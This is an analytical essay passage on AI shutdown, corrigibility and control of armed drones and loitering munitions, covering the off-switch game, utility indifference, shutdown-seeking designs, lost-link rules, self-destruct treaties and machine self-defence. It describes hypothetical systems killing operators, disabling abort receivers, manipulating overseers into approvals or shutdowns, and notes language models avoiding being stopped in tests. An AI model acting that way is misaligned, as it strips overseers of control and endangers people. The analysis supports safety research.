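In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He is not the Hamilton who wrote the RAND study. The Irish Times (2023) reported that he described a simulated test in which a drone earned points for destroying air defences. In his account, the operator sometimes told the drone not to strike, which kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator.

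No such test took place. The Society told Vice that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", and added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that it had run any such simulation, according to Verdict. The War Zone added the correction to its original article.

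The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves. It illustrates the instrumental argument only if the drone's software predicts that the operator will lower its score, attacking the operator is one of its available actions, and its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

The story also assumes that the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to. Suppose there are ten targets and the operator would allow strikes on seven. Under that rule, the drone scores 7 if it obeys the operator and 10 if there is no operator. If every strike instead needs an explicit approval that the software can't forge, the drone still scores 7 with the operator but scores nothing without one. Requiring approval therefore removes the incentive to get rid of the operator, but leaves an incentive to obtain more approvals, for instance by overstating how certain an identification is.

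### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine does better by leaving its off switch working. In the paper's model, a robot tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what that person values. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a strike is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, perhaps because the target may be a civilian vehicle. Acting immediately is worth

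0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

Switching off is worth zero. A perfect overseer stops every harmful strike and no others, so deferring to her is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. The system therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch working instead of disabling it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether its plan is good or bad. This result requires the person's decision to be related to the plan's value. If the switch stopped half of all strikes at random, deferring would be worth only 0.5.

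Real overseers make mistakes. If she wrongly blocks good strikes and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate *e*, deferring is worth

7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*.

| Overseer's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 1 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 1 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 1 |
| 46% | About 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |

Deferring stops being better than acting when the overseer's error rate reaches 6/13, or about 46%. The system can tolerate such a poor overseer only because it is so unsure whether the strike is good. If it were 99% sure, acting would be worth 9.7 and deferring to a perfect overseer 9.9, so an error rate of about 2% would remove the advantage of deferring. A completely certain system would defer only to an overseer who never made a mistake.

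Overconfidence is therefore a serious problem for this approach. Target-recognition software might report 99% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. It would then calculate that an overseer who errs 5% of the time makes the results worse, when she actually raises the value of the strike from 1 to 6.35.

The value of deferring to an overseer also depends on which mistakes she makes. Deferring to one who approves everything is worth 1, the same as acting without her. If she never approves a bad strike, deferring to her is better than acting without her as long as she blocks fewer than 86% of the good ones.

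For a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the gain from deferring, Δ, as

Δ = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *P*.

Here *μ* is the robot's average estimate of the plan's value and *σ*² is the variance of that estimate. *S* measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the plan's true value, and *P* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value her judgment adds, and the second is the value that would be lost if she overruled the robot at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular model of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever it believes and however the person errs.

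Making the robot as unsure as possible would strengthen its incentive to defer, but it would also make the robot worse at choosing which plan to propose, so it doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot's value peaks when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more options to choose from.

Their model also assumes that the robot can get more information only from the person. A munition that could learn more by approaching the target might do better to disable the switch, fly closer and then decide for itself. Waiting may also let the target escape, although in the example deferring to a perfect overseer would still be better unless the chance of escape exceeded 86%. The model treats switching off as harmless, which may not be true of an armed aircraft in flight.

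The most important assumption is that the robot's objective is to benefit the person. An abort order then indicates that the strike is probably a mistake. The order provides no useful information to a munition rewarded only for hits, because a hit on the wrong vehicle may earn the same reward.

### Making a system indifferent to being stopped

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, considers making an AI indifferent to being blown up, an approach that doesn't rely on the system learning anything from the order. In the paper's example, a person has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against humanity. Without this indifference, the AI could respond by taking control of the detonator or the person.

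Developers could make a munition indifferent to an abort order by giving it a reward equal to the value it loses. If continuing a dive is worth 60 to the munition and aborting is worth zero, they add a reward of 60 whenever the operator aborts. The munition then gains nothing by preventing or provoking the order. However, the reward has to match the value of continuing at every moment. If it stayed at 60 while a better view of the target raised the value of the dive to 70, the munition would gain 10 by preventing the abort. If the target moved behind a wall and the value fell to 20, the munition would gain 40 by provoking one.

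A system that values stopping and continuing equally also has no reason to maintain the equipment that stops it. If keeping the abort receiver working used even a little fuel, an indifferent munition would do better to let it fail. *Human Control* (2023) makes a related distinction between a system's decision to obey and whether it and any subsystems have actually shut down. A munition could accept an order to stop and still keep going because its controls jammed.

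Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for more than indifference. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system would tolerate or assist attempts to stop it, avoid deceiving its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and remain correctable as it changed. They analysed several reward schemes, but their institute, MIRI, acknowledged in *New paper* (2014) that none had been shown to meet all the requirements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues interpret the result as showing that this approach at best makes a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

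*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets the stricter condition that, when the person wants a shutdown, blocking it must always be worse than some alternative. In the dive example, the compensation of 60 would not meet this condition because it makes blocking exactly as good as obeying.

Thornley's theorem explains why the problem is hard for an agent with ordinary preferences. As noted earlier, it implies that some agents will cause their own shutdown. It also implies that an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One of his six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself.

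*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the theorem leaves out how a person's request can change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but he drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer stopping. It may care about respecting the request, or it may treat the request as evidence of danger, as in the off-switch game. This is a good reply for systems that give weight to human wishes, but it gives little reassurance about a munition rewarded only for hits.

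Thornley proposes removing an agent's preferences between futures of different lengths. The agent would still prefer a better outcome to a worse one if both took the same time. Shutdown changes the length, so the agent would have nothing to gain by preventing it. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to collect coins efficiently while choosing at random between shorter and longer runs. The agents came close to the ideal on both measures.

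Thorstad's main objection is the loss in performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An agent that chooses each with equal probability averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects ten. The loss grows without limit as the longer run's payoff increases. This would be a severe handicap for a loitering munition, since its purpose is to wait for a better target. In the earlier example, diving immediately was worth 60 and waiting about 137, so choosing evenly would yield an average of just under 100.

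Thornley's proposal also works better for shutdown than for an abort. A munition ordered to break off its dive may keep flying for another hour. The order then lengthens its run, so the munition would have no preference between aborting and hitting the target. But if the order sends it into an empty field at the same moment it would have hit the target, both runs last equally long, and the munition would prefer the hit.

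### Giving a system the goal of shutting down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would shut itself down. Its developers would also learn from the shutdown that the system had become capable enough to escape.

To get useful work from the system, developers would have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach and press it in return for completed tasks. Soares and colleagues' main objection is that the system would then have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. For example, a drone might fly erratically to make its operators switch it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious, which seems reasonable for a program on a server, where a developer can respond to a false alarm by pressing the button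 and investigating.

The goal of being shut down is less reassuring in a weapon. A munition that could get itself shut down by threatening people would have a reason to do so, and it carries an explosive. The result would also depend on what its designers counted as shutdown. If destruction in an attack counted, the munition could reach its goal by diving on anything. If only a safe landing with the warhead disabled counted, it would have a reason to land but would be a poor one-way weapon.

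### Which systems meet the premises

Public descriptions give little sign that today's loitering munitions meet all the premises at once. A Shahed flies to a preset location, and a Harpy follows fixed rules without estimating the consequences of its own loss. Neither appears to represent an operator as something that could affect its success. If a Harop failed to obey an abort command, the cause would far more likely be jamming, a late command or a software fault than a calculation in favour of continuing.

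Route-planning software comes closer to treating survival as a means to a goal. It compares future paths and can include the probability of losing the aircraft, so in a narrow sense it plans ahead and represents its own loss. But engineers usually set the penalty for that loss directly, and the software does not need to model the person who might recall the aircraft. The air-combat studies in the previous section do not show that trained policies reason about being stopped.

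A planning system based on a language model could meet all three premises. Such a system might turn a commander's order into steps and assign them to several drones. Language models can write plans with many steps, and those plans can mention that a drone may be lost or that an officer may cancel the mission. Whether the planner must keep working to achieve the goal depends on the order. To watch a road until Friday, it must keep working for days, but for a single strike it may not be needed after launch.

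The planner might run on a server far from the aircraft, so losing a drone would not stop the planner. It could accept the loss of every aircraft it controlled and still have a reason to avoid an order that halted its own work. A test that measured only how readily it sacrificed drones would not detect that reason.

In some tests, current language models have acted to avoid being stopped, but Thorstad argues that the evidence is too limited to show that they would do so in catastrophic situations. It is also unclear how well these results would apply to a military planner with different training, instructions and controls.

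Engineers could reduce the risk by routing abort orders directly to each drone's flight computer, through a channel that the planner cannot change. The planner then couldn't stop an order from arriving, but it could still influence whether the officer sent one, if the officer relied on its reports to judge whether something had gone wrong.

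## What a weapon does when it loses contact or finds no target

An abort order can stop a weapon only if the weapon receives it. Jamming, hills or a broken antenna can cut off an uncrewed aircraft from its operator, a state called lost link. Most weapons then carry out a response that their designers or crews chose before launch, as they also do when fuel runs low or the search area is empty. The software normally applies this response regardless of the target's value, so there is no indifference point to find.

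A weapon's lost-link rule determines whether it aborts or continues its attack when it loses contact with its operator. If it aborts, an enemy can stop the attack by jamming the link, but if it continues, the operator can no longer call the attack off.

### Six responses

| Response | What it protects | Whom it endangers |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The aircraft and its recordings | People and aircraft along the route, and the ground crew if the machine is armed |
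| Wait | The chance to restore the link or find a target | People who enter the area later, and other aircraft |
| Land | The aircraft | Anyone at the landing site or who finds it afterwards |
| Disarm | People near the place where it comes down | People under the falling airframe, and clearance crews |
| Destroy itself | Secrets, and people who might find a live warhead | People underneath |
| Continue the attack | The mission | People near the target whom an operator might have spared |

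Large reusable drones usually respond to a lost link by flying a stored route home, but they may fail to follow it. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault stopped it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 23 miles into restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. In September 2009, a US crew lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed toward Tajikistan. A US fighter fired a missile at it before it could leave Afghan airspace.

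A weapon that loses contact often waits before returning, because many interruptions are short. The Harpy also waits when its target radar stops transmitting. Waiting uses fuel, so the fuel rule has to take priority over the waiting rule. Suppose a drone loses its link with 100 minutes of fuel left. The flight home takes 60 minutes and the reserve is 15, so it can wait for only 25 minutes, even if its lost-link rule allows 30. If the link fails with 50 minutes of fuel left, the drone cannot get home, so its designers need to have provided another response.

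Some weapons, such as the recoverable Rogue 1, can land nearby. This saves the munition, but someone then has to collect an explosive device. Some loitering munitions can be disarmed in flight, which makes collecting them safer. Even a disarmed munition is heavy enough to kill someone if it falls from several hundred metres.

SIPRI found that loitering munitions usually self-destruct if they find no target in their search area. This prevents a live warhead from lying in a field for years, but its safety depends on where the munition is when it explodes.

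A basic Shahed has no communications link to lose, but it can lose its way, for example when satellite navigation is jammed. In September 2024, a Russian Shahed crossed from Belarus into Latvia and crashed there with a live warhead, which Latvian specialists had to disable. Either the drone had no mechanism to make the warhead safe or the mechanism failed.

### Completing an attack after jamming

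A weapon that turned back whenever it was jammed would be useless against an enemy with enough jammers, so designers have a strong reason to let it finish an attack alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several weapons that can do so.

Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing contact, but only one that the operator had already selected. Otherwise, operators flew the munition themselves and gave up control at the final dive. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with quadcopters that had somewhat more autonomy. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and each drone could then adjust its path without a radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its own vision software, and explode on impact.

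Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025. The drone can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator where jamming makes radio control impossible. Ukraine has good access to the wreckage, but it also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. It is also easier to determine from recovered hardware what a drone could do than what it did in a particular attack.

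The evidence about the Turkish Kargu-2 is weaker still. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is supposed to carry out its precision strikes. A missing connection fits either account, since an operator could have selected the target before the link ended.

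How long the weapon has been out of contact matters as much as who chose the target. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h moves about 70 metres in five seconds and almost 17 km in 20 minutes. If the link fails five seconds before impact, the operator has probably seen everything relevant except a person who appears at the last moment. After 20 minutes without contact, the target may be beside a school, or a different vehicle may be at the original location.

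The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon with degraded or lost communications would not select and attack a target that no authorised operator had chosen. The weapon could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had chosen. This rule would have allowed the Switchblade's behaviour but not the behaviour attributed to the V2U.

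The current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits that sentence but still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon intended to choose new targets after losing contact would therefore count as autonomous, and its designers would usually need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement for urgent military need.

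The 2023 directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that commanders intended. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticised the directive overall, welcomed the addition of a geographic limit. A weapon that can't stay within these limits must end the attack or get more input from its operator. If it has lost its link, it can't get that input and must end the attack. The directive doesn't specify whether it should then return, land, disarm or destroy itself. Losing the link does not by itself trigger the rule, so a weapon that can still hit its target within the limits may continue.

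This is harder to apply to groups of targets. Under the directive, an operator can select "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a group, but not every tank of a certain model. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator with a working link could decide whether the drones should search for the tanks individually. If there is no link, the software has to apply its designers' interpretation of the group, and it may be unable to tell those tanks from others nearby.

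President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the 2023 wording may change.

### Keeping a machine out of enemy hands

A safe landing is a poor outcome if it happens in enemy territory. The best-known case is the RQ-170, a secret American reconnaissance drone that Iran displayed, largely intact, in December 2011. American officials blamed a malfunction. Iran claimed its forces had taken control of it, and an Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that they had jammed its link and fed it false navigation signals. On this account, the drone landed in Iran while its software calculated that it was at its home base.

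The engineer's account is unproven, and Iran had an obvious interest in promoting it. If it is true, the drone followed its return rule as written and landed in enemy hands. If the Americans are right, a fault brought the aircraft down and nothing on board destroyed it. Either way, Iran got an airframe to study and later displayed similarly shaped drones. In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy. A similar shape doesn't prove that Iran reproduced the sensors or the materials that made the original hard to detect.

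In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down an S-70, a large Russian combat drone, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Russia did not publish a full explanation, but most observers inferred that the drone's operators had lost control and that Russia feared it would come down intact. The shootdown prevented an intact capture, but the wreckage fell on Ukrainian-held ground, and Ukrainian specialists recovered parts of the drone and of a bomb it had carried. The need for a fighter suggests that the S-70 had no self-destruct mechanism, or that the mechanism failed. Relying on another aircraft to destroy a drone also has limits, because that aircraft must be close enough to fire and can't control where the pieces land.

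Erasing the software is a less violent option. After a Russian fighter struck an American Reaper over the Black Sea in March 2023, the Reaper's operators reportedly wiped its sensitive software remotely before it crashed. That required a working link, so a drone that has lost contact would need to erase its software automatically. A false alarm could then delete software the drone needs to fly home.

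Cheap weapons have since made it harder to stop an enemy from capturing and studying a design. Ukrainian intelligence learned much of what it has published about the V2U by taking recovered examples apart. American engineers based LUCAS on the Shahed-136, which is supposed to destroy itself on impact. When an army launches thousands of drones, some will fail to explode, and the enemy needs only a few intact ones. A self-destruct mechanism that works 95% of the time would still leave about 50 intact drones out of 1,000 that came down without hitting anything. It could protect a rare aircraft fairly well but could hardly keep the design of a mass-produced drone secret.

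The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed loss of control "to unauthorized parties" among the consequences designers should guard against. Human Rights Watch criticised the Pentagon for deleting those words in 2023, but the current version still requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. Anti-tamper mechanisms make captured equipment harder to examine or alter, but the directive doesn't require a weapon to destroy itself.

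### Treaties that require weapons to end themselves

For more than a century, states have required some weapons to become harmless if they go astray. *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their mark. A torpedo that stayed live after missing a warship could later sink a fishing boat. The convention also requires anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose.

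The convention requires unanchored mines to become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. This is the closest old parallel to a lost-link rule, because the hour starts when control ends rather than when the mine enters the water.

The convention applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party to it, and states without suitable mines had only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". According to a later legal study, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

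The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons, has more exact rules for landmines in its 1996 *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (Amended Protocol II). The protocol distinguishes between self-destruction, which destroys the mine, self-neutralisation, which makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation, which leaves it inoperable because an essential part, such as a battery, has irreversibly run out.

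The protocol requires anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery, rocket or aircraft to have both a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that deactivates them. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them. A back-up that works 99% of the time would be enough if the two mechanisms failed independently. If a hard landing or manufacturing fault tended to damage both, the designer would need a better back-up or fewer self-destruct failures.

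The percentages apply only to activated mines, so a mine that never armed itself doesn't count as a failure. A mine that no longer functions may still contain explosive. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless an army keeps them in a marked, guarded area and clears them before it leaves. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires the mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

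The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, takes another approach. It bans weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions, but its definition excludes some designs. *Definitions of cluster munition, explosive bomblet etc* (2010), a schedule to a British law, reproduces the text. An excluded munition must contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, and each of these must

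- weigh more than four kilograms,
- be designed to detect and engage a single target object,
- have an electronic self-destruction mechanism, and
- have an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A weapon must meet all the conditions to be exempt, so a self-destruct mechanism alone is not enough, however well it performs in tests. None of the conditions sets a permitted failure rate. The limit on the number of submunitions also reduces the harm when mechanisms fail. If a tenth of submunitions fail to explode, a weapon carrying nine will usually leave one or none at a site, while an artillery shell carrying 49 will leave about five.

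### How far the rules fit loitering munitions

None of these treaty rules applies to an ordinary loitering munition in flight, which isn't a torpedo and doesn't scatter submunitions. The mines protocol also covers booby-traps and hand-placed devices that work by remote control or a timer, but its self-destruct rules apply only to mines. It defines a mine as a munition placed under, on or near a surface and designed to explode when a person or vehicle comes near or touches it. A drone that lands beside a road to ambush traffic is a closer case. If its operator watches through a camera and chooses when to attack, it isn't a mine, and it probably isn't a hand-placed device either, because it flew there. If it were designed to explode whenever a vehicle came near, it might be a mine.

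The analogy with mines is strongest for the idea of a limited active life. Like soldiers laying a minefield, a Harpy's crew judges the surroundings before the weapon meets its target, and that judgment becomes less reliable with time. A deadline limits how long the weapon can act on it. The mines protocol is also a useful model for judging a mechanism by its results and for adding a separate back-up in case it fails.

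A flying weapon can travel far in a few hours, so a limit of hours may confine it less than a limit of days confines a weapon on the ground. In the hour that the Hague convention allows, a mine drifting on a current of 4 km/h moves 4 km, while a munition flying at 150 km/h could travel 150 km. A time limit for a flying weapon is of little use without a limit on the area, and the weapon must be able to determine its position even when an enemy interferes with satellite navigation.

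The analogy with mines also fails for the back-up, which is running out of power. A mine with a dead battery stays where it is and stops working, but an aircraft that runs out of power or fuel falls. In March 2022, a Soviet-made Tu-141 drone flew from the war in Ukraine across Romania and Hungary, ran out of fuel and crashed in Zagreb, close to a student dormitory. Nobody was hurt, but the crash shows why running out of power or fuel isn't a safe way to end a weapon's flight.

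Self-destruction has a similar problem. An army can record where it laid its mines, fence off some of them and warn civilians, but a loitering munition may be over an empty field or an apartment block when its time runs out and it explodes. States have included self-destruction in their draft text on autonomous weapons, but for an aircraft the mechanism is safe only if the rule also covers where the mechanism operates. A designer could have the munition fly to an unpopulated disposal area first, but this works only if it has enough fuel left and the area is still empty when it arrives.

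### When the mechanisms fail

The best field evidence comes from mines and submunitions. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, or about 12 in total. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 that had failed.

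That is about 1.7% of all the mines used, from one sector alone. Some may never have armed, and others probably had dead batteries, so the count doesn't show how many could still explode when stepped on. Even so, the Pentagon's figure was a bad guide to what clearance crews would find.

The Israeli M85 submunition also failed more often in combat than in tests. Tests had suggested that around 1% would fail to explode, partly because each had a self-destruct mechanism. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and other explosives, estimated a failure rate of about 10% in a 2007 study of the places in southern Lebanon where Israel had used the M85 the year before. Soft ground, vegetation and uneven landings probably explain some of the difference, because tests tend to use flat, prepared ranges.

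No comparable public figures seem to exist for the self-destruct mechanisms of loitering munitions. Proving a low failure rate would be expensive. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% fail, a tester needs 29 trials in a row without a failure. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 1,000 fail, a tester needs about 3,000. If each trial destroyed a munition that cost $35,000, the price reported for LUCAS, those 3,000 trials would cost about $105 million.

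Testing the main mechanism and its back-up separately would take far fewer trials. A tester could show that the main mechanism fails at most 10% of the time with 29 trials, and that the back-up fails at most 1% of the time with 299. Multiplying these limits gives a combined failure rate of at most one in 1,000, but only if the two mechanisms fail independently. In a flying weapon they often wouldn't, since a damaged flight computer or a navigation error could both disable the self-destruct mechanism and keep the munition from reaching its disposal area.

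## Whether a machine may use force to protect itself

Most of the machines described so far protect themselves by turning back, taking a detour or staying out of range. An armed machine could also shoot at whatever threatens it. Soldiers are usually allowed to shoot in self-defence because their lives are in danger. If nobody is on board, the shot protects only the equipment and the work it was doing for people elsewhere.

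### Arkin's case for holding fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that armed robots may eventually perform better than soldiers on the battlefield, partly because a robot doesn't need to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. Self-preservation need not be the robot's main goal, or a goal at all, and a commander can sacrifice the robot without reservation. It can therefore wait to find out whether an approaching car carries a bomb, even where a soldier who waited might die.

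A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a guard must either fire at the car or wait. If the car is attacking and the guard waits, the loss is *L*. If the car is harmless and the guard fires, the harm is *H*. Assuming that a shot always stops an attack, and leaving out the harm to attackers, firing is the better choice only if the probability of an attack is above

*H* ÷ (*H* + *L*).

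A guard who values his own life as highly as the driver's should fire once an attack is more likely than not. A robot whose loss counts for a hundredth of a life should wait until an attack is 99% likely. If its loss counts for nothing, it should never fire to protect itself.

People do make the mistake that worries Arkin. In July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a fighter about to attack their ship and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. An uncrewed ship in the same position could have let the aircraft come closer, if no crewed ship was nearby. But armed robots have no comparable record of restraint, so the claim that they would behave better is still a prediction. Arkin discloses in a later essay that the US Army Research Office funded some of this work.

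In an interview with Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin said the destruction of a robot means nothing to him, but "maybe for somebody else". His design starts by assuming that a robot may carry a weapon but may never use it on its own, and then works upward from the laws of war.

### Owners and opponents

"Somebody else" includes the owner. If the owner of a Reaper treats losing it as a tenth as bad as killing a bystander, the threshold for firing falls from 100% to 91%. Developers who train a policy with a penalty for losing the aircraft are making a similar choice, though they may not think of it as a decision about when to shoot. A robot's lack of a survival instinct therefore doesn't guarantee restraint.

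The machine's loss may also endanger people. If a drone is watching over a patrol under fire, shooting it down could expose the soldiers to an ambush. The loss *L* then includes some of the risk to their lives, and the threshold for using force may be close to a soldier's. Arkin's argument doesn't cover this case, because the drone is protecting the patrol by defending itself.

Waiting when in doubt also requires software that estimates its uncertainty accurately. The target-recognition software in the off-switch example reported 99% confidence but was right only 70% of the time. If it were set to fire at 99% confidence, it would still fire, and three of every ten shots would hit the wrong target.

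Opponents can take advantage of a machine that never defends itself. In December 2016, Chinese sailors picked up an American underwater glider off the Philippines, near the ship that had launched it, and China kept it for five days. In August 2022, an Iranian ship began towing away a Saildrone, an unarmed American surveillance vessel, in the Persian Gulf, but released it after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. A few days later, another Iranian ship took two Saildrones from the Red Sea and returned them the next day, reportedly without their cameras.

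These seizures support the objection that passive machines invite interference. But the United States recovered all four machines without firing a shot. In the Persian Gulf it relied on a crewed ship close enough to intervene. An owner can't always provide one, especially if the drone was meant to keep crews away.

A machine that is ready to shoot can be exploited too. A hostile government could send fishing boats toward an armed vessel, hoping it would kill someone. In a letter about the Pentagon's rules, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and whether adversaries might use such incidents to undermine American access to bases in allied countries. Publishing the conditions for firing makes such provocation easier, but keeping them secret makes it harder for innocent crews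 to know what to avoid.

### When waiting uses up the weapon

Arkin's argument also assumes that a machine can wait without losing its usefulness. A loitering munition uses fuel while it waits, and if it is a one-way design, it is lost whether or not it attacks.

Suppose a munition calculates a 70% probability that a vehicle in view is a military truck. If we multiply the values from the off-switch example by ten, striking immediately is worth 10 and ruling out a mistake first is worth 70. In this case, the munition could rule out a mistake itself by making another pass over the vehicle.

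With enough fuel for another pass, any munition should wait. When the fuel is nearly gone, the choice depends on whether it can land:

| Munition, with no fuel for another pass | Value of striking | Value of holding fire |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 10 | 0 |
| Recoverable, worth 20, with a 90% chance of landing safely | 10 | 18 |

The one-way munition strikes despite a 30% chance of hitting civilians, because holding fire would gain nothing. The recoverable munition holds fire because its owner values it, the opposite of what one would expect from Arkin's argument. Accepting its own loss makes a machine more likely to hold fire only if it has time to wait.

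Designers can prevent doubtful strikes by requiring a fixed minimum level of certainty, much like the fixed minimum target value described earlier. Operators need such a rule too, because someone who sees that a munition has two minutes of fuel left may feel the same pressure to use it before it is lost.

### Unit self-defence

Outside armed conflict, a military unit that uses force usually relies on a right of self-defence. The public part of the US Joint Chiefs' *Standing Rules of Engagement* (2005) gives commanders a right and a duty to defend their unit against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. Hostile acts include using force to impede the unit's mission. A captain could therefore plausibly treat an attack on the ship's drone as an attack on the unit. The argument is weaker for a drone operating alone, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest American, because it is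 unclear whether a machine can be a unit by itself.

Whether a machine may use force to protect itself depends partly on where the right of self-defense comes from. If it comes from a state's right to defend its armed forces, it can cover their equipment, but if it comes from each person's right to defend human life, an uncrewed vessel has no such right of its own. National laws also differ on whether soldiers may use deadly force just to protect property, so two allies operating identical drones might give them different rules.

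In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice did not exclude the possibility that the mining of a single military vessel could trigger a state's right of self-defence, but the vessel in that case was a crewed frigate. No international court seems to have decided whether an attack on an uncrewed machine could also trigger that right.

Under the law of the sea, a warship must have a crew under military discipline, so an uncrewed vessel may not qualify. The United States nevertheless regards its uncrewed vessels as government property that other states may not seize. Even if that view is correct, an unlawful seizure doesn't automatically justify killing the people who carry it out. Any force used in self-defence must still be necessary and proportionate to the threat.

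### What a machine's survival is worth

In an armed conflict, a military may attack enemy forces without waiting for them to attack first, so self-defence matters less as a justification for force. The rules protecting civilians still apply when a machine shoots back. Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty on the protection of war victims, defines attacks as acts of violence "in offence or in defence". The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers its main rules on civilian harm binding on all states as customary law.

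The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. It isn't settled whether a machine's survival is part of that advantage. Australia and New Zealand declared, when they joined the protocol, that military advantage includes the security of attacking forces, and the United States takes a similar view. These governments probably had soldiers in mind, but a force also includes its equipment.

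It would be reasonable to value a machine's survival by what the machine is about to do. Saving a drone that is guiding a rescue helicopter out of danger provides a direct military advantage, whereas saving one that is flying home with no footage provides very little. A drone's price is a poor measure of that advantage. If its general usefulness counted, an air force with few drones left could accept more civilian deaths to save one than an air force with hundreds could, which would be a strange result. Requiring the advantage to be concrete and direct limits this effect, since most of a drone's later missions are too uncertain to count.

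In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher defended the legality of autonomous weapons in general. They thought people could set conservative limits on civilian harm before launch and adjust them as conditions changed. Human Rights Watch replied in *Making the Case* (2016) that proportionality requires human judgment in each situation and can't be reduced to a calculation made in advance. This objection is particularly strong for self-protection, because the same drone may be vital at noon and unimportant at one o'clock, and a limit set before launch can't reflect that change unless someone updates it.

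### Whether a machine should take more risk

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify their targets and reduce civilian harm. A precaution is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations, including the danger to a crew. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO pilots mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and critics argued that this made it harder to identify targets.

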